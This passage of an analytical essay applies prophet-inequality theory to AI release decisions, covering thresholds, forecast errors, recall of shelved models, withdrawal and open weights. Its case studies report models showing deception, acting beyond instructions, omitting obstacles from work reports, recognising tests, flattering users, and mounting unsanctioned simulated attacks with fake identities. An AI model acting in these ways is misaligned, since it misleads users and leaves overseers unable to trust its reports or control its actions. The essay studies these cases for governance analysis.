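A valid sample for candidate 3 would be the payoff of another model from the same training plan, released under the same conditions. The developer knows how its previous generation of models turned out, but those models aren't valid samples because they came from different data and methods and probably took different tests. The developer could train the same model twice with different random starting points, but that would double the cost and give it a second model to ship.

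Suppose the last three models were worth 10, 20 and 40, and the next three will be worth 80, 160 and 320. Under the single-sample rule, the developer sets a threshold of 40 and ships the first new model, which is worth a quarter of the best. If there were ten new models, each worth twice the last, the first would be worth less than 1 percent of the best. If the new models are instead worth 30, 20 and 10, perhaps because the potential for harm has grown faster than the benefit, the developer rejects them all.

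Adjusting for past growth helps only if growth continues at the same rate. The *Epoch impact report 2025*, from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes an index that combines a model's scores on several benchmarks. The index helped Epoch AI identify a possible acceleration in capabilities around April 2024. If that acceleration was real, a developer extrapolating from earlier models would have underestimated the next ones.

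### How well people predict the next results

Most public forecasts concern benchmark scores rather than payoffs, and some have been far off. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5 percent. That is a rise of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13.

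*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Like *AI 2027*, the respondents overestimated progress on this benchmark, predicting 88 percent by the end of 2025. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their combined forecast across all the benchmarks as about right. Errors on different benchmarks can cancel out when the results are combined, but a developer deciding on one model can't rely on that.

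Forecasts also depend on how hard people will try to get good results from a model. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted a score of 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 with limited effort, and 85 percent with a lot. By mid-2025 the best score was well above 55 percent. Even when the underlying trend is clear, uncertainty about effort can leave a wide range of possible scores, in this case 30 points.

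AI models can't yet forecast these results reliably either. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict benchmark scores from written descriptions of the experiments. GPT-5 had the smallest errors, but its predictions were still off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for results from 2025. It was better at ranking closely matched tests by score. A ranking could help a developer decide what to test first, but setting a threshold requires estimating how good the candidates will be.

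*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models a seemingly easier task, predicting how the score in a single run would develop. Overall, no model did better than assuming the latest score wouldn't change. Giving the models the full context as well as the curve of past scores increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27 percent and made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5. The results varied a lot between data sources, and the models did beat the no-change assumption in two of them.

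Predicting payoffs is probably harder still. Revenue growth is arguably closer to the benefit side of a payoff, and the 2025 survey's combined forecast for it was too low. The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues predict behaviour after release, but only for a model that already exists, and a developer has to set its threshold before it knows how any candidate will turn out.

### What record would justify a threshold

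A developer can use the single-sample rule even if its forecasts are inaccurate, as long as their errors follow the same pattern in the future as in the past. The developer can then turn old errors into new samples.

For each past model, the developer divides the actual payoff by the forecast. Suppose three past models give ratios of 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9, and the forecasts for the next three candidates are 50, 80 and 120. Multiplying each forecast by one of the ratios gives samples of 30, 120 and 108, and the developer uses the largest, 120, as the threshold. If the old and new ratios are independent draws from one distribution, these are valid samples, and the developer's average payoff is at least half of the prophet's, even if the forecasts are usually far off.

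So the shortest usable record has one past forecast and outcome for each candidate in the next sequence. The developer must have written down each forecast before evaluating any of the models in that sequence, and the forecasts and outcomes must be payoffs or something the developer has good reason to think is proportional to them. The record must also include outcomes for the models the developer halted. Otherwise it will contain mostly models that looked good at the gate, and the ratios will be too high.

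Three ratios are too few to show that the pattern of errors is stable. A simple check is to pair each older ratio with a newer one and see whether the newer ratio is usually higher or usually lower. If the pattern hasn't changed, six pairs will all go the same way about 3 percent of the time, and five pairs about 6 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the developer needs at least six pairs, or 12 past forecasts, to detect even a completely consistent drift, and many more to detect a modest one. Over the years it would take to train that many frontier models, the developer's methods would probably change enough to make the oldest forecasts irrelevant.

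GPT-5's average error in predicting benchmark results was large but almost the same in both periods, so large errors can be stable. But those predictions covered more than 2,000 results from many different experiments, and the average size of an error is a poor guide to how often forecasts are far too high. No AI developer seems to have published a comparable record for the payoffs of its own models.

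A shorter record might still justify a range for the prophet's average payoff. The developer could then use the *L*/(*L* + *U*) formula, if the range is narrow enough for the result to beat a random pick.

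## Is approval irrevocable, and are rejected options lost?

At a deployment gate, "irrevocable" can mean that the developer can't withdraw a model it has approved, or that it can't release a model it has rejected. The prophet inequality assumes both, because accepting an offer ends the process and a refused offer never comes back.

If either assumption fails completely, the developer can match the prophet. A developer that can return to any rejected candidate without penalty can test all three candidates in the running example and then ship the best. A developer that can withdraw a released model without penalty can ship candidate 1 at once and replace it whenever a better one arrives. Both average 96, compared with 70 for the best rule without either option.

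In practice, both kinds of reversal usually cost something, and the guarantee depends on how much.

### Going back to a rejected offer

*Lookback Prophet Inequalities* (Benomar, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) studies a decider who can return to a refused offer but recovers only part of its value. In one example, someone looking for a restaurant can walk back to one they passed. In another, a homeowner calls back an earlier buyer, who now offers less or has lost interest.

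In the simplest version, a refused offer keeps a fixed share γ of its value. If γ is 0, this is the classic problem, and if γ is 1, the decider has full recall. When the offers come in a fixed order, the best possible guarantee is

1/(2 − γ)

of the prophet's average. Here is what that means for different values of γ, with the best rule's average in the running example alongside.

| Share a rejected candidate keeps | Guaranteed share of the prophet's average | Best rule in the running example | Its share of the prophet's 96 |
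|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70 | 73% |
| 25% | 57% | 74 | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 78 | 81% |
| 75% | 80% | 82 | 85% |
| 90% | 91% | 90.4 | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 96 | 100% |

Recall also protects the developer when later candidates fail. Without it, the best rule leaves the developer with nothing 40 percent of the time, when candidates 2 and 3 both fail. If the developer can return to candidate 1 at half its original value, it gets 20 in those cases.

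When γ is above 75 percent, the best rule changes to shelving candidate 2 even if it succeeds, because the developer can look at candidate 3 and still come back for most of the 100. So a developer that shelves a good model isn't necessarily being too cautious; it may be able to return to that model later and lose little of its value.

### Where the limit comes from

An example with two offers shows that no rule can guarantee more than 1/(2 − γ). The first offer is always worth 1. The second is worth (1 − γ)/ε with small probability ε and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − γ.

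A decider who takes the first offer gets 1. A decider who waits gets 1 − γ on average from the second offer and, when that is worth nothing, goes back to the first for γ. The total is

(1 − γ) + (1 − ε)γ = 1 − εγ,

which is slightly less than 1, so no rule averages more than 1. The prophet takes the large payoff when it is coming and the sure 1 otherwise, for an average of

(1 − γ) + (1 − ε) = 2 − γ − ε.

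As ε shrinks towards zero, the decider's share falls towards 1/(2 − γ). If γ is one half, the prophet averages nearly 1.5 and the decider gets about two thirds of that. If γ is zero, the example becomes the sure thing and long shot used to prove the classic limit.

A single threshold achieves the limit. Let *q* be the probability that no offer exceeds the threshold *T*. We split the prophet's average into *H*, which comes from the cases where the best offer exceeds *T*, and *L*, which comes from the cases where it doesn't. The base and the bonus work as in the classic proof, and together they give at least

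(1 − *q*)²*T* + *qH*.

When nothing exceeds the threshold, the decider now goes back to the best offer and recovers γ of its value, which adds γ*L*. We also know that *T* is at least *L*/*q*, because the best offer is at most *T* in all the cases that make up *L*. The decider's average is therefore at least

*qH* + (γ + (1 − *q*)²/*q*) × *L*.

The two multipliers are equal when *q* is 1/(2 − γ), and the decider then gets that share of both parts.

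The developer's threshold should also depend on how much value rejected candidates keep. Without recall, the developer can set it at the median value of the best offer. If rejected candidates keep half their value, it should raise the threshold to a level that the best offer exceeds only a third of the time.

### When the value keeps falling

A shelved AI model probably doesn't keep a fixed share of its value, because it loses some whenever its developer or a rival releases something better. Benomar and colleagues allow for this by letting an offer's recoverable value depend on how long ago the decider refused it. They find that the guarantee depends only on the smallest share of its original value that an offer could ever fall to.

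If a rejected offer loses 10 percent of its value at every step, recall doesn't improve the one-half guarantee. An adversary can put enough worthless offers between the real ones that a rejected offer loses almost all its value before the next real one arrives.

This is less discouraging for a developer that knows it has only a few candidates. With three candidates and a loss of 10 percent a step, candidate 1 retains 81 percent of its value when candidate 3 arrives, so the guarantee from the formula is 84 percent of the prophet's average. With 50 candidates and the same rate of loss, the guarantee is barely above half.

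Allowing recall for a fixed penalty doesn't improve the ratio either, however small the penalty is, because the offers could be smaller still. The difference between the developer's result and the prophet's is a much better measure here. If reviving a shelved model always loses 5 units, the developer can reject everything and then revive the best one, so it never has to end up more than 5 units behind the prophet. In the running example, the developer averages 92.

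### Withdrawing a model after release

In a 2024 model by Ekbatani and others, the decider can discard an accepted offer for a later one by paying *f* times the discarded offer's value. Benomar and colleagues note that Ekbatani and others found the best rule when *f* is at least 1 and left smaller fees as an open problem.

In the running example, if *f* is one half, the developer should ship candidate 1 immediately. If candidate 2 succeeds, the developer pays 20 to switch to it, and if candidate 3 then succeeds as well, it pays another 50 to switch again. This policy averages 79. If *f* is 1, the right to switch is worth nothing, and the average falls back to 70.

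That calculation assumes the developer sees each payoff before release. Withdrawal is worth far more when it doesn't. Take the earlier candidate that would probably bring a benefit of 100 but had a 1 percent chance of a hidden harm of 10,000, so that the developer had to halt it. Now suppose the developer notices the harm after release and withdraws the model when only a share *d* of the harm has happened. Releasing is then worth

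0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 × *d* = 99 − 100*d*.

If the developer withdraws when a tenth of the harm has happened, it averages 89, compared with 99 for the all-knowing prophet. Fairly quick withdrawal therefore recovers most of the value.

The larger the harm, the sooner the developer has to withdraw the model. If the harm is a million, releasing the model is worthwhile only if the developer withdraws it before 1 percent of the harm has happened. Some harms don't build up gradually. If a model has already helped someone make a biological weapon, cutting off access the next day won't do much good.

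### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved and replaced

The clearest recent case of a rejected model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On September 28, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

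News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, while Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) described the model as scrapped. A scrapped model is a lost offer on reading A, where the developer chooses between candidates, and a delayed model is only a later release on reading B, where the developer chooses a release date.

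Both descriptions seem partly right. Jackson also reports that OpenAI would keep using the same base model to build future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. So the company gave up one finished version but kept the base model. It also sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

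The new model wasn't clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, though. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety findings, in which the new model did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. A developer that puts a reworked model through the same gate could therefore overestimate how much of the value it has recovered.

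### How much value did the delay cost?

We can make a very rough guess by treating GPT-6.2 Astra as the rejected candidate coming back. GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so it was the newest Astra for 75 days. If a model delivers all its value at a steady rate over a period of that length, a delay of two to seven weeks would lose between about a quarter and two thirds of that value. If every rejected candidate kept the rest, the guarantee would rise from 50 percent to between about 60 and 80 percent.

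This range is little more than an illustration. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, in which case part of its value is new rather than recovered. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have done serious harm, in which case OpenAI lost nothing by shelving it. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks OpenAI was right to withhold the model but points out that the published information doesn't show how likely it was to cause harm. The case shows that a developer can shelve a model and still use much of the work that went into it, but not how much was lost, because nobody can observe those weeks with GPT-6.1 Astra on the market.

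### Claude Mythos Preview and the gate for internal use

Anthropic neither fully approved nor fully rejected Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a system card on April 7, 2026, without releasing the model to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders would have a head start.

This kind of release is easy to reverse. Anthropic could let in more partners, or cut off any that misused the model. The main drawback is delay, and AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the delay did too much harm. Anthropic had been using the first version internally since February 24, and four months later it still hadn't released the model publicly. In the meantime, outside researchers couldn't study it, and the public had less warning of what AI could do. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic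 should have released Mythos soon after training it, but is far from confident about the general argument.

The same post points out that a model that fails the public gate can still be used inside the company, where it may help build its successor. This matters for the theorem because we have been counting a halt as zero, but a model in internal use can produce both benefit and harm. Jackson blames OpenAI's failure to secure its models internally for a series of incidents in which agents targeted outside organisations. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards.

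To get the zero payoff that comes with rejecting a model, a developer has to stop using it as well as decline to sell it. Even then, someone could steal the stored weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in case it becomes useful accepts that risk.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI took back

OpenAI reversed an approval in April 2025. On April 25, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later. In a post the following month, it said that offline evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

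The gate approved a model on misleading results, and a few days of real use corrected the mistake. If the harm from such an update built up evenly over a year, four days would account for about 1 percent of it. In the earlier example, withdrawing the model that quickly would leave the developer with an average of 98 out of a possible 99.

OpenAI could act this fast because it still had the old version to restore. Withdrawing a model is much harder when there is nothing to replace it with, or when customers have built products that depend on it.

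A developer may not withdraw a model even when it can. On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, these included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model had been public for 25 days, and it seems to have stayed on sale, since OpenAI was still using its prices as a comparison in November. A developer that approves a model counting on being able to withdraw it later should probably decide at approval what evidence would lead it to do so.

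### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, approval really is irrevocable, because the developer can't take back the copies.

OpenAI treated the release of its open-weight models in 2025 as irrevocable. Tech Edition's *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer* reports a first postponement in June, which chief executive Sam Altman attributed to an unexpected research breakthrough. In July, Altman postponed the release again for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold, and released the models, called gpt-oss, in August.

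That extra test makes sense because the developer has to assess whatever others might later turn the model into. The *d* in the formula above is 1, so no later discovery can reduce the harm.

Open weights have an advantage for the same reason. Hugging Face's team investigated its break-in with a copy of GLM 5.2 that no company could switch off. No company could switch off an attacker's copy either.

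The other assumption, that rejected options are lost, still fails for open weights. A developer that declines to publish them today can publish them next month, so only the approval is final. Waiting therefore has more option value than it would for a model the developer hosts itself and can withdraw later.

### What remains after access ends

A developer that hosts its own model can stop further use by cutting off access, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model or take back what they learned from it. Other developers may also have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. AI Futures Notes describes the boost to other developers' research as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. Approval of a hosted model can therefore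 become partly irrevocable while the model is on sale, even if nobody steals its weights.

Rejection can also have effects that a later release won't reverse. Jackson notes that some users responded to the news about GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. If those users left for good, OpenAI lost some of its market position.

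But the public doesn't necessarily share the developer's loss. A customer who moves to a rival's equally good and safe model loses very little. If we count benefit and harm to everyone, the lasting loss from a rejection is mainly the help that people didn't get in the meantime, and a bad approval could do much more lasting harm than that.

### When a government can reverse the decision

A developer's approval may not be final even before release. AI Futures Notes mentions that in 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. By November, OpenAI was comparing its new model with a later version of Fable on a public leaderboard, so the controls hadn't kept that line of models off the market.

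The EU's AI Act also covers models already on the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a separate procedure, national authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems that present a risk.

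Under the Act, withdrawal keeps an AI system from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access. If the model's weights are open, the provider can take down its own download page but cannot disable the copies on other people's computers.
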